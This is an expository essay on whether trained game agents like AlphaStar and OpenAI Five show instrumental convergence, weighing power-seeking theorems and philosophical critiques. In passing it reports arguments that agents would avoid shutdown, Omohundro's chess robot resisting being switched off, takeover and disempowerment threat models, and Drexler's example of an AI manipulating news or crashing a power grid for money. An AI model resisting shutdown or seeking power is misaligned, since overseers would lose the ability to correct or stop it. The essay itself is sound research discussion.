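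To find the Sokoban agent's plans, Bush and colleagues trained linear probes, simple classifiers that take a weighted sum of numbers in the agent's memory. For each square, one probe predicted which direction the agent would next enter it from, and another predicted which direction the agent would next push a box off it. The simplest probes had only 160 parameters each, so they could do little calculation of their own. Probes given the agent's memory did far better than probes given the board, which suggests that the agent had already worked out much of the answer.

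The decoded arrows formed routes from boxes to targets, and these routes changed as the agent processed the position. In some examples, the agent seemed to consider an obvious route, find that it would not work and replace it with a longer one. When Bush and colleagues made the agent wait for five steps before moving, the decoded plans became more accurate, as we would expect if the agent used the extra time to search.

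They then changed the agent's plans. They built puzzles with a short route and a long route, where the agent would normally take the short one. Without changing the board, they edited the agent's memory. For each square on the short route, they added the pattern that the probe associated with never entering that square. They also added a pattern for entering the first square of the long route.

When Bush and colleagues changed a layer of the agent's network, the agent solved the puzzle by the long route in 90% to 99% of attempts, depending on the layer. With random patterns of a similar size, it did so in only 28% to 34%. When they tried to make the agent push a box along a longer route, they succeeded in 56% to 81% of attempts, compared with 4% to 32% for random patterns. The plans they had decoded therefore helped cause the agent's behaviour.

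An agent trained by reinforcement learning can thus learn to choose intermediate steps because of where they lead, even if nobody builds planning into it. This makes it more plausible that OpenAI Five or AlphaStar did something similar, but plans are much easier to find in Sokoban, where the whole board is visible, every move has a predictable result, and there is no opponent. The agent's memory was also arranged in a grid that matched the board, which helped Bush and colleagues find the plan for each square. They found evidence of planning in a few other agents and one other game, but left open whether agents in general learn to plan.

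A similar experiment on OpenAI Five could start with the abandoned tower attack. Researchers could find the pattern in the agent's memory that predicts an attack on a particular tower, then add it when the heroes are elsewhere. If the heroes then went to the tower, and random patterns of the same size had no such effect, the pattern would help cause attacks. This would show that the agent had a plan to take the tower, but not that it was pursuing the tower as a means of winning.

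To test for an instrumental subgoal, researchers would have to change what the agent expects the subgoal to achieve. They could alter its internal estimate of how far extra gold would raise its chance of winning, without changing its actual gold or anything else in the game. An agent that gathers gold as a means to winning should gather less when that estimate falls. If it gathers as much as before, it may be following a habit or pursuing gold for the reward that OpenAI attached to it, or the researchers may have changed a prediction that the policy does not use.

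## What power-seeking theorems say about a StarCraft agent

The experiments on AlphaStar and OpenAI Five changed how the agents learned, but the goal was always to beat an opponent, so they can't show whether agents with other goals would gather resources too. Power-seeking theorems address that question mathematically by fixing an environment, varying the reward and counting how many rewards favour gaining power. In StarCraft II, the answer depends heavily on which rewards are counted.

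### Power as average attainable value

The formal definition comes from Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They model an environment as a finite set of states, in which the current state and the agent's action determine the probabilities of the next state. A reward function R gives each state a number. V*(s) is the largest discounted total reward an agent can expect if it starts in state s and acts as well as possible. A powerful state is one from which an agent could do well under many different reward functions, so Turner and colleagues average over a distribution of them:

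POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s) − R(s)],

where γ is again the discount and E is the average over reward functions. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the present state, which the agent can no longer change. The factor in front turns a discounted total into an average per step.

Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and γ is close to 1. A state the agent can never leave has a power of 1/2, the average reward. A state from which the agent can choose between two states to stay in forever has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two rewards. With n such choices, the power is n/(n + 1), so each extra option adds less than the one before.

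### Why most rewards favour more options

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) illustrates the central argument with Pac-Man. If Pac-Man goes left, a ghost kills him, but if he goes right, he survives and can end up with either a cherry or an apple. There are six ways to assign the values 10, 5 and 0 to death, the cherry and the apple. Death gets the 10 in two of them, so going right is better in the other four.

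The same argument works for any three values. If an assignment makes death the best outcome, swapping death's value with either the cherry's or the apple's produces one that favours survival. Each assignment that favours death therefore has two partners that favour survival, and no two of these assignments share a partner.

Turner and colleagues generalise this by taking any reward function and listing all its permutations, which are the ways of reassigning the same rewards to different states. They prove that if the futures available after one choice include a relabelled copy of those available after another, at least as many permutations favour the first choice as the second. The proof also requires that the agent can't reach those futures in some other way. "Most" reward functions means most permutations in this sense, and the result doesn't give the probability that a designer will choose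 any of them.

The tendency also depends on how far ahead the agent looks. When the discount factor γ is 0, only the next state matters, so having more options later makes no difference. The theorems cover far more environments when the agent maximises its average reward over an endless future.

The action that leads to more power isn't always the best one for most goals. Turner and colleagues give an example in which one action leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and another to a state with a power of 2/3, but the second action is optimal with probability 2/3, so it is the better choice for most reward functions in that example. StarCraft players face a similar choice when they could build a larger economy but an immediate attack would win.

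### Five end states and three shapes

Nobody would choose most permutations of a realistic reward. In Pac-Man, for example, the player earns points for eating dots, and shuffling those points among all possible screens would make some screens good and others bad arbitrarily. Alexander Turner, the lead author of the original theorems, addressed this in a later essay by considering rewards that depend on only a few features of a state.

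In his small example, an agent can go left or right. On the left it can stay forever in either of two states, one blank and one marked with a triangle. On the right it can stay forever in any of three states: one blank, one marked with a circle, and one marked with a star.

If each state can have its own reward, the theorem guarantees that at least half of the permutations favour going right. The guaranteed share is n/(n + 1), where n is the number of separate copies of the left-hand states that the right-hand states contain. Here n is 1, because the three states on the right can contain only one copy of the two on the left. If all five rewards are different, a direct count gives a higher share, with the best reward on the right in three-fifths of the permutations.

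Now suppose that the reward depends only on the shape, and blank states earn nothing. There is one shape on the left and two on the right, so n is 2 and the guaranteed share rises to 2/3. With weights of 3, 2 and 1, for example, the triangle has the largest weight in two of the six permutations, and a shape on the right has it in the other four. But if all three weights are negative, the agent prefers a blank state, which it can find on either side, so going right is only as good as going left.

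The tendency to seek power can also disappear depending on which features the reward uses. If the reward depends only on whether the agent is alive or dead, half the permutations give death the higher reward, even if survival states outnumber death states by 1,000 to 1. Turner found that the tendency also disappears for optimal agents if their goals can depend in any way on their whole history of actions and observations. In a deterministic environment, every such goal that favours going left has a counterpart that favours going right.

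### An agent rewarded for minerals and gas

Turner's StarCraft II case applies this approach to a trained agent. At the end of each game, the agent receives a weighted sum of the resources it holds. With only minerals and gas, the reward is

α₁ × minerals + α₂ × gas.

Turner fixes the opponent's policy and the whole training procedure, including the network and the length of training. He varies only the weights and asks how likely training is to produce an agent that plays in a particular way.

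Suppose the reward weights are 1 for minerals and 2 for gas, and a well-trained agent can finish with 3,000 minerals and 1,000 gas. It earns a reward of 5,000, or 7,000 if the weights are swapped. An agent that loses its base in the opening minutes finishes with little of either resource, so both sets of weights favour surviving and gathering. If the weights are 1 and −2, the agent should gather minerals and avoid gas, and swapping them reverses which resource it gathers. Every set of weights with at least one positive entry gives the agent a reason to gather something, so there is no need to count permutations.

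The argument fails when both weights are negative. With weights of −1 and −2, the highest possible reward is zero, which the agent earns by spending everything and gathering nothing more. Swapping the weights leaves both negative, so the same behaviour is still best. If both weights are zero, the agent earns the same reward in every game, so training gives it no incentive to gather.

The conclusion therefore depends on which weights a designer might plausibly choose. If each weight were equally likely to be positive or negative, three of the four combinations would include a positive weight. But the theorem doesn't include that assumption about designers.

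Turner's agent also fails the reward test for gathering, because it is rewarded for gathering resources. Its instrumental subgoals are the things that help it gather, such as building workers, defending bases and staying alive. An agent trained to win has reasons to pursue these too, and would differ from Turner's agent mainly when it could finish the game. Turner acknowledged that people could have worked out most of this without the theorems.

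### A rival who can interfere

One reader objected that an agent with negative weights might still seek power in a two-player game. If the opponent could stop the agent from getting rid of its resources, the agent would have a reason to destroy the opponent first. Turner replied that he had assumed a fixed opponent, and that in StarCraft II an agent can spend its small starting stock on a unit or two, after which the opponent can't force it to acquire more.

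The reader then imagined games that start with much larger stocks of resources. An agent that wanted to spend everything would need longer to do so, which would give its opponent more time to interfere. It might therefore build an army and cripple its opponent before throwing its resources away, so two such agents would compete for resources even though each wanted to end up with none. Turner accepted that other games could create these incentives but maintained that the standard version of StarCraft II does not.

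They were describing different games, and both points seem right. The incentive depends on whether the agent can reach its goal before anyone can stop it. Fixing the opponent's policy doesn't remove the incentive, because a fixed opponent can still attack or obstruct. Another reader made the related point that two players who both want to lose their own resources have little reason to fight.

The first reader also asked whether constructing buildings counts as seeking power, since minerals spent on one building can't be spent on anything else. Turner answered with a version of power, defined earlier with colleagues, that counts only what an agent knows how to achieve. In their example, an agent can reach five end states, but two of them can be reached only through two particular actions among an astronomically large number. With random rewards between 0 and 1, an agent that acts at random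 has a power of 1/2. One that knows how to reach the three easy end states has 3/4, and one that knows how to reach all five has 5/6.

This version suits StarCraft better, because advanced units give little power to an agent that hasn't learned to use them, even if a perfect player could win with them.

### AlphaStar had one objective

DeepMind, by contrast, rewarded AlphaStar mainly for the result of the game. The rewards 1, 0 and −1 can be assigned to a win, a draw and a loss in six ways, and a win gets the highest reward in only two of them.

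An agent that most wants to lose doesn't need an economy, because it can leave its base undefended. One that most wants a draw has to survive without destroying its opponent, which probably takes some economy against a strong player. Building an economy would therefore be the better choice under between a third and two-thirds of the six permutations of win, draw and loss. This count is much less useful for predicting AlphaStar's behaviour than knowing that DeepMind rewarded it for winning and that winning usually takes an army. AlphaStar's mining is evidence about only one of the six permutations, the one it was trained on.

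### From optimal policies to trained ones

In May 2023, Turner added a note to his essay calling it "practically irrelevant to alignment", the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their designers intend. He still thought its narrow technical claims were correct, but he objected that it treated a reward function as the agent's goal, when reward usually supplies the signal that adjusts the network. He also noted that real policies are not optimal. He has since suggested that the theorems are more informative about goals represented inside an agent than about the rewards used to train it.

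This criticism applies only partly to the StarCraft case, which concerns what training produces rather than which policy is optimal. But the theorems can't prove that training with positive weights will produce an agent that gathers resources. That is a prediction about reinforcement learning, and it could be wrong if the agent never discovers how to run an economy.

Turner and Tadepalli replace the assumption that agents are optimal with a condition they call retargetability. A training process is retargetable from one set of outcomes to another if, whenever its settings favour the first set, some permutation of those settings favours the second. If n different permutations do this without producing duplicates, at least n times as many settings favour the second set as favour the first. The condition requires that changing the reward changes what the agents do.

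Turner and Tadepalli's main example is Montezuma's Revenge, a video game in which the player explores rooms and collects items. The agent's reward is a weighted sum of the items it holds at the end, much like the reward in Turner's StarCraft case. The first room contains a key, and a later room contains a sword. Suppose both items have positive weights, and an agent takes the key and stays in the first room. Turner and Tadepalli infer that the key must be worth more than the sword, and that swapping the weights would therefore make the agent leave. But an agent that could collect both items would have a reason to leave the room regardless of which was worth more, just as a StarCraft agent with two positive weights has a reason to gather both resources.

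DQN, an early deep reinforcement learning algorithm, never learned to leave the first room, so no change to the weights could make it go for the sword. The version of AlphaStar trained without human games may have had the same problem. Human data allowed a change in reward to affect how AlphaStar used its economy, but the penalty for departing from human play kept its behaviour close to that of humans, whatever the reward favoured. So it is unclear how retargetable AlphaStar's training was overall.

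Turner and Tadepalli speculate that more capable training methods will be more retargetable, and so will produce agents that tend to seek power. They did not see how to apply their main theorem to environments with infinitely many states that the agent can only partly observe. StarCraft II has a finite but enormous number of states, and fog of war hides many of them, so a proof for the full game would be difficult even without a learning opponent.

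Many different goals can fit the same training rewards. In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) assume that the agent learns one of these goals. They then consider a new situation where the agent can either shut down or avoid shutdown, and prove under simplifying assumptions that it is likely to avoid shutdown.

AlphaStar's training left similar uncertainty. An agent trying to win and an agent trying to destroy every enemy building would have earned the same reward in nearly all of AlphaStar's games, but they could behave differently elsewhere. Recorded matches can't distinguish between such goals, and they contain no choice about shutdown like the one Krakovna and Kramar consider.

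### Thorstad's objections

In *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad doubts that the theorems support the conclusions people draw from them. He distinguishes the claim that power would help agents achieve many goals from the claim that many agents would pursue it. Money would help him with many of his goals, he writes, but he wouldn't rob a bank for it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. To support fears of catastrophe, the theorems would also have to show that agents would pursue enough power to disempower humanity permanently.

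In StarCraft, it is easier to infer from something's usefulness that an agent will pursue it. AlphaStar's only reason not to mine was that something else might do more to help it win. Its behaviour is therefore weak evidence about agents that have to weigh power against other things they value.

Thorstad also points out that Turner and colleagues prove results about keeping options open and avoiding shutdown, but only conjecture that agents accumulate resources. The difference matters in StarCraft, where a player could keep options open by saving minerals, but could gather more later by spending them on workers now.

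Another objection is that the theorems assume almost nothing about the people who design the agent. Thorstad imagines someone deciding whether to help an old lady, insult her, mug her or murder her. Most permutations of the true moral values of these acts favour something other than helping, but that is no reason to expect a reasonably decent person to harm her. Similarly, four of the six permutations of AlphaStar's reward favour a draw or a loss, but AlphaStar played to win because DeepMind had not chosen the reward at random.

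Thorstad's Dreamland example shows that the theorem's implications depend heavily on how states are counted. He replaces the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave, where it can do things like count sheep. If the network is large enough, the theorem implies that most permutations favour entering it. Defenders of the theorem could reply that a sensible agent would see all these states as much the same, but then they can no longer argue that agents avoid shutdown because it is only one state among many.

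In a StarCraft version of the example, a player who concedes could spend eternity arranging furniture in a waiting room. If every arrangement had its own reward, most permutations of the rewards would favour conceding early. Turner's reward for minerals and gas treats all the arrangements as the same outcome, so the waiting room changes nothing. Rewards based on features therefore avoid the absurd result, but only by assuming something about what the designer cares about, and Thorstad says the theorems lack such assumptions.

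His remaining objections matter less for StarCraft, where an agent has no moral reason not to mine. He argues that the theorems model agents as clever enough to overpower humanity but too simple to understand why they shouldn't, that they leave out moral motivation, and that designers might easily fix some of the problems the theorems identify.

### Near-absolute power and winning a match

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), the philosopher Christian Tarsney defends part of the convergence claim without relying on reinforcement learning. Tarsney considers an agent that maximises the expected value of a randomly generated utility function that favours no outcome in advance. The agent gains power when it can bring about a wider range of probabilities over outcomes. It is more likely to choose one position over another if the first lets it do everything the second does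 and more, and it almost certainly will if the first widens its range in every direction.

This result applies well to information when getting it uses no resources, because an agent can always ignore what it learns and act as it would have done anyway. Scouting in StarCraft does use resources, so the result shows only that an agent has some reason to want what a scout would find, not that it should send one.

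Tarsney proves that many positions can't be ranked by power unless we know more about the agent's goals. We can adapt his example to a match that ends in a win, a draw or a loss. In position A, the player can rule out any one result, leaving the other two equally likely. In position B, the player can raise the chance of any one result to 60%, leaving 20% for each of the others.

| What the agent values | Best expected value in A | Best expected value in B |
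|---|---:|---:|
| A win or a draw is worth 1, a loss 0 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Only a win is worth 1 | 0.5 | 0.6 |

An agent that is satisfied with a draw prefers A, while one that cares only about winning prefers B. Neither position is more powerful for agents in general. Tarsney concludes that the claim that agents tend to seek power has some truth, but may predict little about what they do when their options involve trade-offs like these.

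He makes an exception for agents that could gain absolute or near-absolute power, where absolute power means the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No position could serve any goal better than absolute power, so most agents would find it attractive unless gaining it required too great a sacrifice or they could already expect nearly everything they wanted. The claim is less useful for prediction in a world of many competing agents, where none can hope for that much control and seeking power is risky.

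In the model of Turner and colleagues, a player is closer to absolute power just before winning a match than after winning it. Victory ends the game and leaves the player with nothing more to choose, so it is an end state with as little power as defeat. Just before victory, a player who has destroyed the enemy's army can finish the game, concede it or keep playing, and could also pursue most other goals on the map. An agent that wanted to win would use this position to end the game, but one that wanted power over the match for its own sake would stay there.

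When players are equal, neither can count on reaching such a position, and trying can lose the game. This is closer to Tarsney's world of many competitors. How much an agent would risk for dominance also depends on both players' goals. Tarsney notes that agents need not compete for power when others are willing to go along with their wishes. Two players who both want to win can't both control the result, so each has a reason to weaken the other. If one player wants to lose and the other wants to win, the first already has all the control it needs and has no reason to build an army to get more.

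## Whether the games show convergence or only what their rules require

In *Instrumental Convergence Bounty* (2023), Logan Zoellner offered $100 on the forum LessWrong for a real-world example of instrumental convergence. He wanted to test his mathematical definition of corrigibility, which weighs an AI's success at a task against the resources it exploits. The example had to be surprising, reproducible and natural, by which he meant that nobody had built it to demonstrate convergence. He was fairly sure he could write a small simulated world that demonstrated it, and he would not have been impressed by someone else's.

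Zoellner ruled out Civilization IV, a strategy game about building an empire, as a test because he found it unsurprising. One commenter replied that a theory should pass its unsurprising tests first. The commenter suggested examining how a trained agent acquires resources in any game that has them, adding that "alphastar should definitely work". Zoellner answered that he wanted a case where the agent takes power even though a correct solution exists that does not maximise power. He wrote that taking over the world is the intended outcome in Civilization IV.

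The commenter asked whether agents acquire resources as a means, and Zoellner asked whether they acquire far more than they should. AlphaStar could be a good example of acquiring resources as a means, even if it shows nothing about excess. But a sceptic can doubt that it is a good example, because the rules of StarCraft II make resources necessary and AlphaStar had only one goal.

### Resources the designers made necessary

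StarCraft II's designers made players spend minerals on every soldier they build, so AlphaStar's mining might reflect only the game's rules.

Another commenter on the bounty argued that such behaviour stops being surprising once we understand how the agent works. The commenter's example was an agent trained to raise its score in Montezuma's Revenge. It may surprise us that the agent collects keys it can use only later, until we learn that it builds a model of the game and searches that model for reward. The agent collects the keys as a means to a higher score whether or not this surprises us, so a lack of surprise is no reason to dismiss an example.

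Another problem with the objection is that the rules make minerals useful for winning but do not guarantee that training will produce an agent that mines and spends well. Under the same rules, the version of AlphaStar trained without human games rated below the easiest built-in bot. OpenAI's early agents kept avoiding Roshan even after the fight had become worthwhile. It is therefore informative when an agent does find a useful means. But human players had already found most of the means AlphaStar used, so a better answer to the objection is the Generals.io agent, which learned to take land without human games or a reward for land.

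The rules also do not determine how much a player should gather, since whether an early attack or a larger economy is better depends on the opponent. Measurements of AlphaStar's economy would therefore be more informative than the fact that it mined at all.

Defenders of the AlphaStar example can also reply that many real tasks share this structure. A business has to pay for staff and premises before it sells anything, and a laboratory needs equipment to make discoveries. Nobody designed these tasks to make resources useful. Bostrom argued that such needs are widespread, so if a business's need for money seems obvious, that supports his claim.

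This reply works better for some tasks than for others. One passage in *Toy model convergent instrumental goals*, a LessWrong post and discussion, suggests that agents converge more strongly in richer and more competitive environments, even when the shared behaviour temporarily goes against what they want. StarCraft II is an extreme case because players have many resources to gather, one player's win is the other's loss, and the two have nothing to trade. A program that proofreads a document has no such rival and gains little from a second computer. AlphaStar played in the kind of environment where we would most expect convergence, so its behaviour is weak evidence about milder ones.

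### One goal, many opponents

The reference article *Instrumental convergence* describes convergence as the observation that widely different goals can lead to very similar strategies. Its example is a huge machine strung with superconducting cables. We could identify the machine as the product of advanced alien technology without knowing its purpose, because many purposes would call for something like it. This reasoning assumes convergence rather than testing it. AlphaStar's mining can't test it either, because AlphaStar would mine whether many goals lead to mining or only winning does.

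DeepMind's league supplies little of the missing variety, even though it trained 12 agents side by side and accumulated almost 900 distinct players, including frozen copies. Vinyals and colleagues explain that the types of agent differed mainly in how the training procedure chose their opponents.

The three main agents, one for each race, played one another and past members of the league. They faced an opponent more often if it beat them more often. For example, an agent that lost 60%, 30% and 10% of its games against three past opponents would meet them in the ratio 6:3:1. Three main exploiters played only the current main agents, and six league exploiters played past members of the whole league. DeepMind rewarded all twelve agents for winning.

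Varying the opponents made the agents much stronger. In DeepMind's simplified tests, adding both types of exploiter raised the main agents' rating from 1,540 to 1,824. Under the Elo formula, that gives them an expected score of about 84% against main agents trained without exploiters.

Different opponents may also have led agents to gather different amounts of resources. A main exploiter had to beat only the current main agents, so it might have done well with an early attack and few workers. A main agent had to hold out against hundreds of past players and may have needed a larger economy. Such a difference would show that gathering depends on the situation, as the switching test requires, but not what agents with other goals would do. Vinyals and colleagues did not report the exploiters' economies.

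The pseudo-rewards for following human build orders came closer to varying the goal. An agent rewarded for opening with aircraft and one rewarded for opening with cheap soldiers had partly different objectives, and both needed minerals. But DeepMind also rewarded both for winning, and the build orders came from people trying to win. The same problem affects the preliminary agents given an incentive to build a particular unit. DeepMind does not appear to have trained any agent on a goal unrelated to winning.

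### A chess engine that wanted to advance its king

The entry that won Zoellner's bounty did change a game-playing program's goal. A user called Hastings modified Stockfish, a chess engine that searches ahead and scores the positions it could reach, by adding a reward for each step the king took up the board. Hastings hoped to produce fake games that made the Bongcloud, a joke opening, look strong. With a shallow search, the engine moved its king forward immediately. With a deeper search, it mostly attacked the other player, which made the board safer for the king, and advanced the king only late in the game.

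Hastings had made the engine about eight years earlier and found its attacks annoying, so the example can't have been arranged to show convergence. The example also fits Bostrom's condition that an agent's goal must extend some way into the future. An engine that searches only a few moves ahead can't account for the benefit of clearing the board first.

Zoellner asked whether the engine's other scoring rules, such as those for bishops and open lines, might have outweighed the reward for advancing the king at greater depths. Hastings thought he had removed all of them except the infinite value for checkmate. This exception weakens the example considerably, because an engine that values checkmate above everything already has a reason to attack.

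Another commenter suggested removing the special value for checkmate, and Hastings agreed this was the right next step. The engine would still have an incentive to avoid losing early, because its king could not advance after being checkmated. It would also have an incentive not to win early, because checkmating its opponent would end the game before its own king had crossed the board. If the engine captured dangerous pieces but delayed checkmate until its king reached the far side, we could be much more confident that it was attacking to protect the king's advance.

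The engine did not converge on valuing all its pieces, as ordinary chess engines do. Hastings wrote that it no longer seemed to understand the value of any piece except the queen, which he guessed it kept because the queen helped the king advance. Stockfish found these moves by searching, so the example shows what is useful for an unusual goal, but not whether training would lead an agent to seek those useful things.

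OpenAI's hide-and-seek agents provide another small test. Hiders and seekers had opposing goals, yet both learned to use boxes and ramps. They were rewarded according to whether the hiders were seen, not for using objects.

Another reader of the bounty predicted that two StarCraft agents rewarded for gathering resources would, with enough training, start fighting for control of the map. This would be the reverse of AlphaStar, which gathers resources in order to fight. The reader guessed that someone had already run such an experiment but did not name one.

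Civilization would allow a wider comparison, since a player can win by conquest, by culture or by launching a spacecraft. Researchers could train one agent to win by each route and compare how much land and gold the agents acquire. All three would still be trying to beat rivals, but only one would have conquest as its goal.

### Taking more than the task needs

Zoellner's favourite example of excess was the strawberry problem, in which someone asks an AI to duplicate a strawberry. The AI could take over the world to maximise research on strawberries, an unwanted side effect of a modest request. A commenter pointed out that even the correct solution would need equipment, experiments and general knowledge of biology. Zoellner agreed that the AI would have to gather some resources, but he wanted it to stay within a budget or reply that it could not do the task.

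DeepMind set no such budget for AlphaStar. A win earned a reward of 1 whether AlphaStar finished with 50 unspent minerals or 5,000, and whether its army was slightly larger than needed or ten times too large. AlphaStar could still lose by gathering too much, but once a player is safely ahead, a further surplus does almost no harm and gives some protection against mistakes. DeepMind did not require restraint, so a lack of it would not be a fault in AlphaStar.

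OpenAI's reward made matters worse for this purpose, because it paid heroes for gold whether or not they needed it to win.

A commenter objected that "instrumental convergence" was the wrong name for what Zoellner wanted to see, which was an AI trained on an arbitrary goal taking over the world. The commenter compared this to asking for examples of cars but accepting only a red 2005 Toyota Camry. Another participant proposed calling the narrower phenomenon "resource domination".

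This seems right about Bostrom's definition, which covers modest as well as extreme resource gathering. However, the same objection included a definition from LessWrong's wiki, in which agents pursue "potentially unbounded" instrumental goals. If we take those words seriously, it matters how much an agent gathers, and StarCraft II is a poor place to measure that because the population limit and the map's fixed supply of minerals cap what a player can gather.

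### An experiment with a price on surplus

To find out whether agents take more than they need, researchers would have to vary the goal and penalize excess. Generals.io would be practical for this because an agent has already learned to play it well from scratch. Researchers could give separate agents the following objectives, with no reward for land. The table shows how much land an agent should take if there is a small penalty for taking land and it takes land only as a means to its objective.

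| Objective | Opponent never attacks | Opponent attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Capture the enemy general | Enough to build one attacking army | Enough to attack and defend |
| Still hold its own general at turn 300 | None | Enough to defend |
| Have a unit in a chosen corner at turn 300 | A path to the corner | A path, and enough to defend it |
| Lose its own general quickly | None | Little or none |

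If the agents with the first three objectives all took land for defence when the opponent attacked, they would be using the same means for different goals. If the agent that only had to hold its general also spread across the map against a harmless opponent, it would be taking more land than it needed for its task.

The size of the penalty for holding territory determines how much territory is too much. Suppose an agent scores 1 for reaching its objective, and researchers subtract a fixed amount for each cell in the largest territory it held during the game. In this invented example, more land always improves the chance of success, but each additional cell improves it by less than the one before.

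| Land held | Chance of success | Score with no price | Score at 0.0015 per cell | Score at 0.005 per cell |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 20 cells | 70% | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| 40 cells | 90% | 0.90 | 0.84 | **0.70** |
| 60 cells | 95% | 0.95 | **0.86** | 0.65 |
| 80 cells | 96% | **0.96** | 0.84 | 0.56 |

With no penalty, the agent should take 80 cells to gain one extra percentage point in its chance of success. It should stop at 60 under the lower penalty and at 40 under the higher one. Researchers could estimate the real chances of success by training copies of the agent under different limits on land. They could then tell whether an agent that took 80 cells under the higher penalty was being sensibly cautious or taking too much.

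Training an agent with the price would show only that it can learn to avoid paying it. A more revealing test would tell the agent the current price and vary it during training, but only for some objectives. Researchers could then add the price to an objective that the agent had never had to pursue with one. If the agent took less land when the price rose, its restraint would have carried over to that objective; otherwise, it would have learned restraint only for the objectives that had a price in training.

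Zoellner would probably not have paid for this experiment, because someone would have built it to study convergence. His rule guards against demonstrations in which the author has arranged the answer. This experiment would still be informative, because the agents could gather too much, too little or the right amount.

### From useful to pursued to catastrophic

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow tests whether Bostrom's thesis holds. He distinguishes the Convergent Instrumental Value Thesis, that power is useful for many possible goals, from the Instrumental Convergence Thesis, which adds that superintelligent agents will pursue power.

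Gallow imagines choosing an agent's desires at random and asks which choices it would then tend to make. He finds a bias towards choices that leave less to chance. For example, a coin flip between two outcomes can never be better than both of them, so an agent that can pick either outcome directly has no need to flip. Gallow also finds a bias towards preserving one's desires, which neither StarCraft II nor Dota 2 can test.

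Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, reports that Gallow also finds some tendency to keep options open. But keeping options open need not mean taking control from others. Gallow argues that disempowering humans could remove options, because the agent would have fewer others to interact with. A StarCraft opponent offers no options of this kind, so AlphaStar had nothing to lose by weakening it. The games therefore omit one of the main reasons an agent might have to let others keep some power.

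Thorstad also names the claims he separated in his earlier paper. Goal Realization is the claim that certain things are useful for many goals, and Goal Pursuit is the claim that many intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things. Catastrophic Goal Pursuit adds that they would do so to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity if the agents succeeded. He argues that many writers define instrumental convergence as Goal Realization, but the argument for catastrophe needs Catastrophic Goal Pursuit.

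He illustrates the role of the stronger claim with an argument by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. Carlsmith argues that people will be able to build powerful AI agents and will have strong incentives to do so, that safe agents will be much harder to build than dangerous ones that look attractive, and that some of the dangerous ones will seek power over people until humanity is disempowered. Instrumental convergence supports the claims about difficulty and power-seeking. If agents wanted only modest amounts of power, neither claim would lead to catastrophe.

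The rules of StarCraft II and Dota 2 are enough to establish Goal Realization for one goal, winning. For example, it was clear from the rules, before AlphaStar, that minerals help a player win. The trained agents, most clearly the Generals.io agent, provide some evidence for the step from usefulness to pursuit, because they show that training can produce agents that pursue useful means. This evidence is still far short of establishing Goal Pursuit, which concerns many kinds of agents with many goals. The power-seeking theorems consider many goals, but they do not provide examples of trained agents with those goals.

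The games do not support Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. AlphaStar destroyed its opponents' bases because DeepMind had trained it to win a game that players win by destroying bases. Evidence for the catastrophic claim would be an agent that crippled others in pursuit of a goal that did not require it, and that caused harm it should have cared about.

Thorstad also considers an argument for the catastrophic claim based on misalignment, which means an AI having goals that people would not want it to have. He replies that slight misalignment is not enough to make an AI dangerous. An AI that valued people drinking green tea a little too much would be misaligned but hardly dangerous. A dangerous AI would have to care far too little about the harm of disempowering people, or value some other goal so highly that achieving it outweighed that harm.

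Two of the examples Thorstad discusses resemble the excess that Zoellner was looking for. Researchers trained one agent to open chests with keys, and when keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests. Another learned to harvest trees where they were plentiful, then cut them down so quickly in new surroundings that it caused deforestation. The key-collecting agent would fail the switching test, because it kept collecting keys when they no longer served their original purpose. It had apparently learned to pursue keys as an end in themselves. OpenAI Five could have learned to pursue gold in a similar way, but its recorded games do not show that it did.

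Thorstad thinks such failures become less likely as systems grow more capable and learn from a wider range of situations. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to imagine being superintelligent with the sole aim of curing cancer as quickly as possible. Asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up its research, it refused and gave moral reasons. This shows that a language model can recognise an unstated limit on a goal, but it is much weaker evidence about what the model would do during a long task if its training had rewarded only the result. AlphaStar and OpenAI Five can't help answer this question, because neither learned from anything that described harm to people, and no action in their games could cause it.

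## Whether the end of the episode contains the behaviour

AlphaStar and OpenAI Five competed hard for resources and territory, but only until the match ended, when they lost everything they had gathered. Neither had any reason to prepare for the next match. This suggests a reassuring argument that an agent can reach professional strength at a long, competitive task without pursuing goals that outlast it. On this argument, if developers keep giving AI systems tasks that end, they may get the skill they want, and any pursuit of power will end with the task.

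The argument also answers Omohundro, whose chess robot resists being switched off because its goal is to play well in every future game. A robot whose goal covered only the present game would have no reason to stay on after that game ended.

### Drexler's bounded tasks

Drexler (2019) makes a general version of this argument in *Reframing Superintelligence*. He expects people to use AI mainly for services, such as translating a book or designing a machine part, and thinks nearly all such tasks have natural limits in scope and duration. Bostrom had argued that almost any level of intelligence can serve almost any final goal, and Drexler points out that this includes small goals that are soon complete. Google's translation system has no goal beyond the sentence it is translating. A more intelligent translator need not have one either, and acquiring resources for the long term would only waste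 effort.

Drexler argues that stronger optimisation makes a system less wasteful and less disruptive if designers bound its objective and penalise resource use and side effects. Optimisation then doesn't favour distant or much later effects, because they add nothing to the system's score. Many people worry that stronger optimisation makes a system more dangerous, because the system searches harder for ways to raise its score. Drexler thinks this worry applies to open-ended objectives with few limits on resources.

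Drexler also reports a difficulty that the AI researcher Marvin Minsky raised in about 1990. An agent trying to play the best possible game of chess could benefit from converting every resource it can reach into chess-playing machinery. The goal covers only one game, but nothing limits how well the agent should play or what it may use. To contain this behaviour, a task therefore needs a limit on resources as well as a stopping point. In StarCraft II, the map set that limit.

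Drexler thinks discussions of reinforcement learning often confuse the training system with the agent it produces. The agent doesn't have to seek reward, and it learns nothing by acting unless someone feeds its experience back into training. Because developers control a digital system's memory, they can also keep how it performs one task separate from what it learns across tasks.

He did not conclude that reinforcement learning is safe. He imagines a system with internet access and the objective of moving as much money as possible into certain accounts. The system could bet on a fall in share prices and then cause one by manipulating the news or crashing a power grid. The training method could be the same as in a video game, but the objective is open-ended and the actions affect the real world.

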